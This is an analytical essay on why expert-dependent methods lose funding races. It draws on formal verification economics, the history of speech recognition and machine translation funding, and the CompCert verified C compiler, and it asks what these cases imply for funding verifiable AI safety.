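# Why methods that need domain experts lose funding races, and what that means for verifiable AI safety

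## Formal verification, its costs, and why money might avoid it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to show that a system meets a written specification, which states precisely what the system must do or must never do. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, aircraft software and computer chips this way. The technique works, but few people use it. For *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026) looked for software that had been both verified and put into service, and ended up with 32 systems, from projects that began between 1989 and 2021.

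Over the same decades, far more money went to machine learning, which is compute-scalable, meaning that it keeps improving as its users buy more computing power and data. Formal verification has mostly been expertise-bound. Its output depends on the number of trained specialists, so extra money buys little extra progress in the short run. One explanation for the funding gap is that funders prefer methods that can absorb their money. Another is that proofs about software have seldom been worth what they cost. Which explanation is right matters to the researchers who now hope to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. If it is the first, a patient funder could do a lot of good by supporting this work, but if it is the second, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

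### One line of code

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. Programmers long computed the middle of the remaining range, from `low` to `high`, as `mid = (low + high) / 2`, rounded down. Jon Bentley proved a program with a line like this correct in *Programming Pearls* and then tested it, but it was still wrong, as Bloch recounted in *Extra, Extra* (2006). Bloch had put the same mistake into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

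The fault is in the addition, because an ordinary integer in Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Half of that is still negative, so the program tries to read an item at a position that does not exist. This happens only with a list of about a billion items, which nobody had in the 1980s.

A specification for the line might require that, for all integers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ 2,147,483,647, the computer's result equal (low + high)/2, rounded down, as calculated in arithmetic with no size limit. About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs meet that condition. A machine trying a billion pairs a second would need some 73 years to test them all, so testers try a few. Roughly half of all the pairs overflow, so a tester who fed random pairs to this one line would have found the bug at once. But people tested the whole search on the lists they had, which were too short to cause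 an overflow.

A proof covers every pair. Take the repaired line, `mid = low + (high - low) / 2`. Since low is at least 0 and at most high, the difference lies between 0 and high, and the subtraction cannot overflow. Half of the difference is no larger than the difference itself, so adding it to low gives at most high, and the addition cannot overflow either. Finally, low is a whole number, so it can move inside the rounding without changing the result:

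low + ⌊(high − low)/2⌋ = ⌊(2·low + high − low)/2⌋ = ⌊(low + high)/2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is what the specification requires.

Bentley also had a proof, but it holds for mathematical integers, not the fixed-size integers a computer uses. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean: the program that checks the proof, the model of the language and hardware, and the specification. Bloch's article contains a second, unintended example. In 2008 he had to correct his own fix for C and C++ because Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, noticed that it relied on an overflow whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

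Big projects face the same risk. Huang and colleagues report that 22 teams in their survey depended on some unverified element. The team behind one of the systems, Ironclad Apps, found a bug in its verification tools and three more in its specifications. CoCon, a program for managing academic conferences, had a proof of confidentiality, but a bug in its unverified web interface made privacy violations possible. Specialists have had the most success in making the proof checker smaller. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of that name, keeps the trusted core small and invites outsiders to write independent versions, since a disagreement between two versions reveals an error in one of them.

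### How much of the work people do

A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) is software that lets a person write a proof and then checks it. It can handle nearly any property that mathematics can express, but a person has to find the proof. An automated solver settles certain logical questions without a human-written proof. One common type, the SMT solver, searches for values that would violate the property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds.

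Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* shows how a programmer can check the midpoint line with a solver through SBV, a Haskell library. The programmer writes the code and the property to check, but no proof. For the original line, the solver returns a counterexample in which low is 2,147,475,456, high is 2,147,483,646, and the computed midpoint is −4,097. For the repaired line, it finds no overflow and confirms that the midpoint is correct for every permitted input.

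Model checkers, another kind of automated solver, examine every state that a design can reach, and the number of states grows quickly. Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, calculates that three independent processes of four steps each can interleave in 34,650 ways, and that giving each process five possible starting states raises the count above four million. He recommends checking a small version first and then renting a cluster of computers for the large one. So part of formal verification already scales with compute, within limits. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes a spectrum with fully automated tools at one end, which can prove only certain properties of certain programs. At the other end are proof assistants, which let you try to prove any property, but "you just have to do it all by yourself".

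Formal verification requires proof engineers, specialists who write and maintain machine-checked proofs. Wayne says they need to know mathematics, computer science, the application, the intricacies of the particular program, and the intricacies of the particular prover, "which is a specialty unto itself". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the usual example of the seL4 kernel, whose 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to prove correct. A Microsoft team that relied heavily on solvers later produced 5,000 verified lines in 3.7 person-years. Wayne calculates that this is four lines a day, about twice the rate for seL4.

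Solvers do not always save labour. The largest effort in the survey by Huang and colleagues was verifying the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which took 250 person-years even though the team used a set of automatic analysers. The staff grew from 15 to 95. Most of the effort went into comparing the code with its specification, which began with people translating English requirements into mathematics.

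### Three things one might verify

People who call for verification in connection with AI want to verify at least three different things, and success with one is weak evidence that the others can be verified.

The broadest case is software in general, including software that AI writes. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that cost was always the obstacle to formal verification and that AI is removing it. Kleppmann adds that proof suits language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model's hallucinations do no harm. He would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than have people review it.

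A narrower aim is to verify the infrastructure that runs AI, including operating systems, networks, hardware, and the sandboxes that confine AI agents. For example, a proof might establish that no program inside a sandbox can write to files outside it. This does not require understanding how the AI model works internally. Some of the people who began with more ambitious aims have moved in this direction. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), whose old web address contained the initials of guaranteed safe AI, announced at the end of 2025 that it was turning towards AI security.

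Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving a bound on the harm an AI system can cause, relative to a mathematical model of its environment. The first difficulty is writing the specification. Wayne asks how to specify formally that a program "should distinguish parks from birds", and has no answer beyond showing pictures. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes a simpler case, in which researchers at the American firm spent several years on a formal specification of the PDF file format, working with the body that maintains the standard. The result neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. The essay argues that proof is "merely expensive" once a good specification exists, but that no such specification exists outside a few areas such as compilers, parsers and kernels. If document formats are this hard to specify, harm is surely harder, and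 the proof would also depend on the model of the environment being correct.

### The break-even model

Mike Dodds is a scientist at Galois, which he describes in *Proofs in the Wild* (2024) as an employee-owned contract research shop of 110 people. He has sat through many sales calls about formal methods, and most of them end without a project. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* gives his explanation. Every project has costs, which include staff time and disruption as well as money, and benefits, which include sales and peace of mind as well as security. Each client has a break-even line, and only projects above it go ahead. Dodds points out that the celebrated verified systems don't refute this, because research funders paid for them.

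Dodds offers no formula, but a simple one catches most of the idea. A proof is worth buying when

s × Δp × L × T > S + P + U × T

Here L is the loss from a failure, s is the share of that loss the buyer bears, Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of failure, and T is the number of years in service. S is the cost of the specification, P is the cost of the proof, and U is the yearly cost of upkeep.

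In this example with invented numbers, a company has a component that will run for ten years. A specification costs $0.3 million, a proof $2 million and upkeep $0.1 million a year, for a ten-year total of $3.3 million. Without the proof, the component has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $30 million, of which the company bears $10 million and other people $20 million. The proof removes three quarters of that risk; the rest lies in the trusted base or outside the specification. The company could also spend $0.3 million on better tests, which would cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%.

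| Who decides, and in what situation | Cost of the proof over ten years | Expected loss avoided | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funder who counts everyone's losses | $3.3m | $4.5m | Yes |
| The company, counting its own losses | $3.3m | $1.5m | No |
| A funder who counts everyone's losses, after the better tests | $3.3m | $2.25m | No |
| The company, after the better tests, if AI cuts the proof to $0.2m and upkeep to $0.02m a year | $0.7m | $0.75m | Barely |

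In the third row, the tests avoid $3 million of expected loss for $0.3 million. Once they are in place, even a public-spirited funder should decline to pay for the proof, which is uncomfortable for advocates of proof. Dodds likewise says that cheap methods come first for real clients, and that many have hardly begun on those. When Galois verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, people had already been auditing that code for years. He thinks the market for such cases is tiny. In the last row, the specification has become the largest single cost, so further savings on proof would matter less and less.

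Timing makes the problem worse than the table suggests. In a theorem-proving project, nearly all of the benefit comes at the end, when the main theorem is proved. A client may learn that a modest first payment would buy some definitions, whereas a few tests may find a few bugs within a week.

The cost of maintaining proofs is harder to estimate. Spiwack counts it among the biggest costs, since one small change to a program can require changes to many proofs. But Huang and colleagues found several teams that spent far less on repeating a verification than on the original. The seL4 team verified a large new feature with under 10% of the initial effort.

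### Five reasons for staying away, and a rival

Specialists are hard to hire quickly. Kleppmann estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can write large software proofs, but calls this a wild guess. When so few people can do the work, part of any increase in budget goes to raising their pay.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a field employs 100 specialists at $200,000 each, its $20 million annual budget doubles, and a 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.25% more specialists. The field would then employ about 115 people at about $348,000 each, so doubling the budget would have bought only 15% more work. If the field had years to train newcomers, a 1% rise in pay might bring in 4% more specialists, and the same $40 million would employ about 174 people at $230,000 each. A field that buys computer time at a fixed price can double its hours immediately, though its progress may not double.

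There is evidence for this mechanism in science generally. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee found that American government spending on research raised scientists' wages significantly, and concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000), the economist Paul Romer made the related complaint that policymakers had subsidised the demand for scientists without asking whether universities would supply more. Neither was studying proof engineers, and the shortage there may be easier to fix than it looks. Huang and colleagues report that the engineers on SHOLIS, a naval system that took 19 person-years to verify, needed only two courses, of five and ten days. Seven other teams in the survey, though, including the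 one behind the verified compiler CompCert, thought their technology too difficult for an average developer.

Avoided failures are also invisible. A crash leads to an investigation and a bill, but *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) observes that when verification finds a bug and somebody fixes it, there is hardly anything to measure. A funder who judges by past results will tend to undervalue a method that works by preventing failures.

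Buyers of formal verification often do not bear the losses that bugs cause. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality because their cost falls on users, not on the developer. Galois describes a maker of high-assurance systems that had no interest in making its product more correct, because correctness neither won nor lost it sales. The company was very interested in cheaper compliance testing, because it could not sell the product without that testing.

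Verification has no simple measure of progress. A speech recognition team can show a funder an error rate that falls every year. This is partly why the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods fed with computing power tend to overtake hand-built expertise, was so easy to see in that field. A verification team produces a theorem that the client probably cannot read. An honest summary of the result for the Amazon library ran to 30 or 40 technical caveats. Dodds describes how such caveats disappear as a result is passed up through a client's organisation, until the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* calls for shared tests of AI systems on realistic verification work, and the firm is building a private exam of that kind. This would give AI developers a score to improve,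 but the score would not show a buyer what any particular proof is worth.

Finally, results tend not to transfer to the next project. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes a "Formal Babel" in which each tool builds its own foundations and the C language alone has dozens of incompatible mathematical accounts. Even within one project, little can carry over from one proof to the next. In the Amazon work, a proof for keys of any size took nearly as much effort as the first proof, which covered certain fixed key sizes. Huang and colleagues saw many teams abandon their verified systems soon after finishing them, but also found good cases of reuse, including a hardware-design tool that reused part of CompCert along with its proof.

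Funders may instead have looked at formal verification and judged, correctly, that it returns too little. Bernardi and colleagues cite the advocates' favourite statistic, an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022, but a funder needs to know how much of that loss proofs would have prevented and cheaper methods would not. Wayne thinks the amount is very small, because getting software from 90% to 99% correct is much easier than getting it from 99% to 100%. He considers full verification of code a waste of money for most of the industry. Wayne teaches formal methods for a living and Dodds sells them, so both are arguing against their own interest.

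The trading firm Jane Street is a useful test because several of the other explanations fit it badly. It loses its own money when its software has bugs, and its programmers are unusually comfortable with advanced programming languages. Yet for 25 years it judged that formal methods were not worth their cost, except in special cases such as hardware design. In June 2026 it announced that it was building a formal-methods team, saying that AI had made proofs cheaper and checking code more urgent. The firm seems to have based both decisions on expected returns. But one firm is thin evidence, and some teams in the survey by Huang and colleagues, including those behind Britain's iFACTS air-traffic system and the Lockheed C-130J aircraft, reported that verification measurably reduced their costs. Huang and colleagues caution that published accounts mostly describe successes.

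### Three senses of "underfunded"

People who call verification underfunded may mean only that it gets less money than rival methods. That is plainly true compared with machine learning, but it doesn't show that verification should get more, since nobody thinks all methods deserve equal budgets.

They may mean that it gets less money than its returns justify, so moving a dollar to it from the next-best use would do more good. That depends on what additional money would achieve, so a field with impressive past achievements can still be a poor place for more funding, for instance because everyone able to do the work is already doing it.

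Or they may mean that it is structurally underfunded, meaning that it gets less than its returns justify because of how funding is decided, not because of a passing fashion. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) explain the standard economic example: research benefits people who did not pay for it, so private markets invest less in it than would be best for society. They also show that more money is not enough. The US National Institutes of Health's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stalled, which seriously disrupted the market for researchers and left old problems with scientific careers unsolved.

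Not all of the five reasons support a charge of structural underfunding. It does occur when buyers escape the losses, as when the company in the table turns down a proof whose total benefit to everyone would have exceeded its cost. Invisible benefits and the lack of a score also produce it if they lead funders to underrate what verification achieves. Scarce specialists and poor transfer lower what the next dollar buys, so a funder who holds back because of them may be judging correctly. They support the charge only where training people or building shared foundations would repay its cost, but no single funder could capture enough of the benefit to pay for it.

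## Speech recognition and translation, where statistics displaced linguists

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers working on Russian machine translation mostly wrote dictionaries and grammar rules, which required linguists. American agencies funded this work until the mid-1960s, when they concluded that it returned too little. When substantial funding resumed in the 1980s, most of it went to statistical methods that learned from recordings and text and needed few linguists. This is probably the clearest case of a method that depended on experts losing its funding to one that could scale with computing power.

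### The ALPAC report

The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated translation as something the government buys, and compared prices.

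The Air Force's machine translation service, in which people corrected a computer's output, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for in-house human translation and $33 for contractors. Another government office, the Joint Publications Research Service, produced translations for $16 per 1,000 English words. Seven editors who ranked ten samples mostly preferred that office's work, but by the committee's own statistics the sample was too small to settle the matter. Physicists who read uncorrected machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". There was also no shortage of translators, since the US Employment Service had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

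The committee also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, such as "TNT is produced from coal." These sentences read better than any of four later systems' translations of a real article on space biology. The demonstrators had used simple or selected text, and the committee called such results "deceptively encouraging".

People tend to forget that Pierce's committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science, whatever its practical use. Pierce asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres, more than the roughly $2 million a year that agencies had been spending on machine translation. According to its covering letter, the request arose from a fear that agencies would read the report and stop funding computational linguistics altogether.

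Something close to that happened. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions were still working on machine translation. Some projects carried on, including one at Wayne State University, according to a history of the report by Pangeanic, a translation company. The committee's arithmetic on translation looks sound, and anyone applying the break-even test would have reached the same answer. The damage to linguistics is harder to defend, because the committee had judged that work worth paying for.

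### Pierce's letter, DARPA's first attempt and IBM

Pierce next criticised speech recognition, making two main complaints in his 1969 letter *Whither Speech Recognition?* The first was that a laboratory would report 95% accuracy under favourable conditions, performance would drop drastically under others, and outsiders could not tell whether the field was advancing. The second was that matching patterns of sound was an artful deception, "apt to succeed better and more quickly than science". According to Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, most replies have failed to address these complaints. Pierce also thought that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Sadaoki Furui (古井, 2015), in an article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*, recalls that this judgement stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several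 years.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was less discouraged, and from 1971 to 1976 it paid several laboratories to build systems that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and errors of meaning less than 10% of the time. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the target. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review of the programme, Harpy understood 95% of its test sentences, while a system from the firm BBN understood 44%. But the teams had chosen their own subject matter and grammars. Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 possible next words at a typical point in a sentence and BBN's about 196, so nobody could say how much of Harpy's lead came from an easier task. DARPA did not fund a successor to the programme.

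The statistical method that eventually won matured at IBM. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, managed the company's speech recognition group from 1972, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, and co-wrote a 1983 paper setting out the group's approach. IBM funded the work itself, so it did not need to persuade an outside funder during those years. Jelinek is famously said to have remarked that the recogniser got better whenever he fired a linguist, though versions of the quote differ.

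### How rules improve, and how counts improve

A hand-written grammar contains rules such as "a singular subject takes a singular verb". Such a rule covers an unlimited number of sentences, including those where many words separate the subject from the verb. But each new rule can interfere with the old ones, and the number of pairs that might clash grows with the square of the number of rules. A grammar of 200 rules has 19,900 such pairs, and one of 400 rules has 79,800. Someone who understands the whole grammar has to sort out the clashes, so hiring a second linguist doesn't halve the work.

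Ambiguity makes the problem worse. ALPAC credited computers with one real discovery about language, which was that reasonable grammars allow many readings of ordinary sentences that no listener notices. A grammar that permits five readings doesn't indicate which one the speaker meant.

Jelinek's group turned the problem into a calculation. Given a sound recording A, the computer looks for the word sequence W that is most probable. By Bayes' rule,

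P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

Since P(A) is the same for every candidate W, the computer can ignore it and choose the W with the largest P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words at all. A simple language model, the trigram, predicts each word from the two before it:

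P(word₃ | word₁ word₂) ≈ count(word₁ word₂ word₃) / count(word₁ word₂)

Suppose that in a collection of travel enquiries, "a flight" is followed by "to" 400 times and by "two" once. The two words sound alike, so the acoustic model can't tell them apart. From these counts, the language model rates "to" as 400 times as likely as "two" after "a flight", without anyone having to write a rule about prepositions.

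More text improves these estimates. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, and a million words of text can contain at most a million of them, or 0.1%. The program must guess for the rest. Ten million words could supply up to ten times as many sequences. Text and transcripts cost money, but a transcriber needs only to understand the language, and millions of people do. Faster computers also let researchers fit larger models and test an idea overnight.

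Progress of this kind is expensive but fairly predictable. For example, if each doubling of the data cut errors by a tenth, halving the error rate would take between six and seven doublings, or about 95 times as much data. A manager can budget for that, but has no comparable way to estimate what the next 200 rules from linguists would achieve.

Sphinx, a Carnegie Mellon speech recogniser, made far fewer errors when it was given simple information about word order. Lee, Hon and Reddy reported in 1990 that, on a task with a 997-word vocabulary, it got 29% of words wrong when any word could follow any other. The error rate fell to 6% with a list of permitted word pairs, and to 4% with probabilities attached to the pairs.

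The linguist Noam Chomsky had pointed out in the 1950s that a model with a window of a few words must miss any longer dependency. He was right, but this limit mattered less than he expected. Church, who helped lead the statistical revival, says that attempts to handle unusual long-distance dependencies tended to "break more cases than they fix". Short-distance dependencies were more common, so engineers gained more by getting those right.

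### A score that managers could show

DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s with a new way of running research, which Mark Liberman, a linguist who worked on these programmes, calls the common task method. In an abstract for the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, he dates it to 1987 and says it began as a safeguard against fraud. The method met Pierce's first complaint almost exactly. Everyone worked on the same recordings. A neutral body, usually the government's standards institute, kept back a test set and scored every entry by the same rule, and the teams then had to explain their methods to one another.

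The usual score was the word error rate:

(words substituted + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

If someone says "show flights to Boston" and the computer prints "show flight Boston now", it has got one word wrong ("flight"), left one out ("to") and added one ("now"). That is three errors for four spoken words, so the word error rate is 75%.

Charles Wayne, the DARPA manager behind much of this, described the arrangement in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991). The paper lists ten groups that DARPA was paying for spoken-language work and notes that AT&T was taking part in the tests without DARPA funding. DARPA therefore got a major laboratory's work for free. Wayne was already planning to replace one test set with a harder one. Such replacements explain why the error rates below do not fall steadily.

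| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1,000 words, strict grammar | Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences |
| 1990 | 997 words, read aloud | Sphinx got 4% of words wrong with its best language model |
| Mid-1990s | Telephone conversations, unlimited vocabulary | The best systems got about 43% of words wrong |
| 2016 | Telephone conversations, unlimited vocabulary | Microsoft's system got 5.8% of words wrong |

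The last figure comes from Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft, who measured professional transcribers at 5.9% on the same recordings.

A manager could take a falling curve to a superior who knew nothing about speech. This mattered at DARPA, where managers changed often. A timeline by Olive (2006) names six people who ran its speech programmes between 1983 and 1996. Liberman has argued in lectures that the score let funding start, because sceptics no longer had to trust the researchers, and let it continue, because sponsors could see progress. He adds that scientists who had resented a test twice a year began running the scoring program themselves every hour. A summary by AAAI, the American artificial-intelligence association, of an article by Liberman and Charles Wayne also credits strong multiyear funding, larger data sets and rapidly growing computing power. *What's New in Government-sponsored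 Speech Recognition Research*, in Speech Technology Magazine, records that DARPA's speech funding nevertheless declined in the late 1990s.

Word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning, so dropping "not" from "do not descend" counts the same as dropping "the" from another sentence. Laboratory results also made the systems look better than they were. Church quotes two researchers who surveyed the field in 1993 and conceded that error rates were much higher in real-world conditions. Judging work by a score can also narrow a field. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that the main conference had few statistical papers in 1990 and few of any other kind a decade later. Church writes that he and his friends had wanted to be included and ended up leaving little room for anyone else.

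### Sutton's bitter lesson and Hooker's hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes their system, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale with computing power, and draws on chess, Go and computer vision as well as speech.

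Sutton's speech example supports his claim about search more than his claim about learning. He counts DARPA's contest of the 1970s as a victory for statistics, but Harpy won by searching quickly through a network that people had compiled from a hand-written grammar. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had moved into the design of neural networks, for example into the built-in assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Spending on computing has since risen enormously and AI has kept improving with it, which favours Sutton but doesn't answer Brooks's point about design.

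In practice, Sutton's rule also gives funders little guidance where there is no easy and reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. All of his examples have such a test. In chess, the rules determine who won, and in speech recognition, researchers can compare the output with a transcript.

Sara Hooker gives luck a larger part in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software of its day, and that people then mistake this fit for merit. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but the networks took off only when people began running them on graphics chips made for video games. One objection is that people also build hardware for ideas that already work, as Google did when it designed chips for neural networks. Another is that the theory is hard to test, because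 nobody can observe how the losing ideas would have done on machines built for them.

Data explains the shift to statistics in 1980s speech recognition better than hardware does, since grammar writers and statisticians could use the same general-purpose computers. Church recalls that a collection of one million words seemed large in the early 1980s, and that by 1993 many sites had hundreds of millions.

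Church described a pendulum that swings between theory and data every twenty years or so, and he suggested that theory might return in the 2010s. He admits that he drew the curve to make a point. If he had been right, the linguists' loss would have been temporary. Instead, neural networks removed still more of the hand-written parts. They did learn the long-distance dependencies that Chomsky had worried about, but they learned them from text.

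### What carries over to verification

Statistics could replace grammar because dictation customers wanted the right words, and a program that got more words right was a better product whether or not it used a grammar. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% halves the corrections a user has to make.

People who pay for a proof want a guarantee that covers every input, which a low average failure rate doesn't provide. A program that handles a billion random requests a day and fails on one in a billion will fail about once a day, but an attacker who learns which request breaks it can make it fail at will. A proof that covers half the possible inputs still leaves the attacker the other half. So a method with a steadily falling bug rate may take much of the market from verification where buyers can tolerate occasional failures, and still be no substitute where they can't.

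Methods based on firm theory also make failures easier to diagnose. Church quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, on programs of this kind, such as those that navigate spacecraft. When they misbehave, observers can see that the behaviour departs from the theory and work out why. Verified software has a similar advantage, because a failure must come from the trusted base or from outside the specification. Error rates don't measure this, so a funder who looks only at scores will ignore it.

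Proofs are much easier to score. In shared tests like those Galois proposes, a proof checker can score them more cheaply and strictly than human transcribers could score speech recognition, but only after somebody has written down the theorem. Such a score could do for proof tools what the word error rate did for speech recognition, and it now helps AI theorem proving improve with more compute.

Specifications look more like translation, which proved much harder to score than speech because there is no one right translation to compare an answer with (White 1998). DARPA's 1992 and 1993 evaluations therefore used comprehension tests, panels of judges, and ratings of how fluent the translation was and how much of the meaning survived (White 1993). Two specifications of the same program can likewise differ and both be reasonable, or agree and both omit what matters. When DARPA returned to machine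 translation in 1991, Charles Wayne made working out how to evaluate it an important part of the first phase. A funder who wanted to run a common task on specifications would also have to start by working out how to evaluate them.

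## CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof

A compiler translates a program from a language people write, such as C, into instructions a processor can run. A compiler's specification is simpler than most, because the translated program should do what the original does. In 2005 Xavier Leroy, a researcher at the French computing institute Inria, and his colleagues officially began work on CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of roughly that property. The proof took a few person-years and has held up well in testing. Even so, almost everyone who writes C uses GCC or LLVM, which have no such proof.

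### What Leroy proved

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), describes a program's behaviour by what an outsider can observe: its inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Let S be the source program and T the compiled one. The theorem is:

If the compiler accepts S and produces T, and S cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B, T ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

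where T ⇓ B means that T can behave in way B. The implication runs only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression. The compiled program may have fewer possible behaviours than the source, but it has no new ones.

The compiler may reject a program, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. Leroy leaves that problem to ordinary testing. The theorem also does not cover source programs that can go wrong. Compilation preserves errors in a program's logic, so CompCert would faithfully translate the faulty midpoint line from binary search, including the overflow.

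The theorem is most valuable to people who have already verified their source code, because a compiler bug could otherwise introduce errors that their proofs had ruled out. It guarantees that whatever they have proved about the source program's observable behaviour also holds for the compiled program.

### The proof, pass by pass

The 2009 version of CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages on the way to assembly code for the PowerPC processor. The main stages are:

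| Stage | What the compiler does |
|---|---|
| Clight (a large subset of C) to Cminor | Makes operations that depend on data types explicit, simplifies loops, decides which variables must live in memory |
| Cminor to RTL | Chooses machine operations and arranges them in a graph of possible paths |
| Within RTL | Computes constants in advance and removes repeated calculations |
| RTL to LTL | Assigns variables to the processor's registers, or to memory when registers run out |
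| LTL to Mach | Puts the graph back into a sequence and lays out the memory for each function call |
| Mach to assembly | Expands each operation into PowerPC instructions |

Leroy's team gave every language the compiler uses a precise mathematical meaning and proved separately that each pass adds no new behaviour. It follows that the whole sequence of passes adds none.

To prove a pass, they define when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one. They then show that for every step of the original, the translated program can take steps with the same inputs and outputs and arrive at a matching state. By induction, the match lasts for the whole run. This shows that the translated program can do whatever the original does, which is the converse of the theorem. But the languages in CompCert are deterministic, so each program has exactly one behaviour and the two directions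 are equivalent.

The difficulty lies in choosing the right definition of a match. Suppose a program sets x to 5, sets y to x + 1, and prints y. Nothing reads x after the second step, so the compiler can put y in the register that held x. A definition that required every variable to keep its value would fail here, because the value of x is gone. Leroy requires only that

R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every variable r that the program may still read

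where R(r) is the variable's value in the original program, φ(r) is the place the compiler assigned to it, and R′ gives the contents of that place. With this definition, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction.

CompCert's method for choosing registers is hard to prove correct, so Leroy verified a small checker instead. An unverified program proposes an assignment, and the checker confirms that no two variables in use at the same time share a location. If the check fails, compilation stops. This saved a good deal of proof work, but CompCert might sometimes refuse a valid program.

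In 2009 the proof started from Clight, a simplified form of C that unverified code produced from the source text. By the time of Leroy's talk *Verifying a compiler* (2011), it started from a fuller language, CompCert C, and included the pass that moves side effects out of expressions. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the main theorem in version 3.17 still doesn't cover parsing, printing the assembly code, assembling or linking. Users must also trust the proof assistant, the tools that turn the verified definitions into a runnable program, and the mathematical descriptions of C and the processor. Leroy considered these descriptions perhaps the most delicate part of the trusted base.

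### Cost, speed and who paid

The 2009 version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 76% of those lines were proof, 14% were the compiler itself and 10% defined the languages. Leroy reported 50,000 lines and four person-years in 2011. The Hasp Project's lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* give about 100,000 lines and six person-years as of 2018. Wang and colleagues count 149,038 lines in the relevant parts of version 3.17, and estimate the accumulated work at several dozen person-years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures unless it includes much more than the core proof.

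At an invented rate of $200,000 per person-year, six person-years cost $1.2 million. French taxpayers paid for the early work through Inria and the national research agency ANR, according to Wikipedia's *CompCert* article. The German company AbsInt now develops the compiler, which is free only for noncommercial use.

How fast CompCert seems depends heavily on what it is compared with. The 2009 figures in the table come from Leroy's own small set of test programs, run on a PowerPC machine. Wang and colleagues measured the 2026 figures on an ordinary x86-64 processor.

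| Comparison | Running time of programs compiled with CompCert |
|---|---|
| 2009, GCC 4.0.1 without optimisation | Less than half as long |
| 2009, GCC 4.0.1 with basic optimisation (O1) | 7% longer |
| 2009, GCC 4.0.1 with more optimisation (O2) | 12% longer |
| 2026, GCC 15.2 at O2, 29 small programs | 26% longer |
| 2026, GCC 15.2 at O2, ten runs of six larger programs | About 68% longer |

Among the larger programs, the database SQLite ran at nearly the same speed with either compiler, while a particle simulation took more than twice as long to run when compiled with CompCert. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger programs only once, so these results are provisional.

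More money could probably have narrowed the gap. In 2009 each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Rocq, and the team averaged about 14,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, another pass of similar difficulty would have taken one person six to eleven weeks. Aggressive optimisations are harder to prove correct, but CompCert is also slow partly because its budget was small, and its slowness is one reason few people use it.

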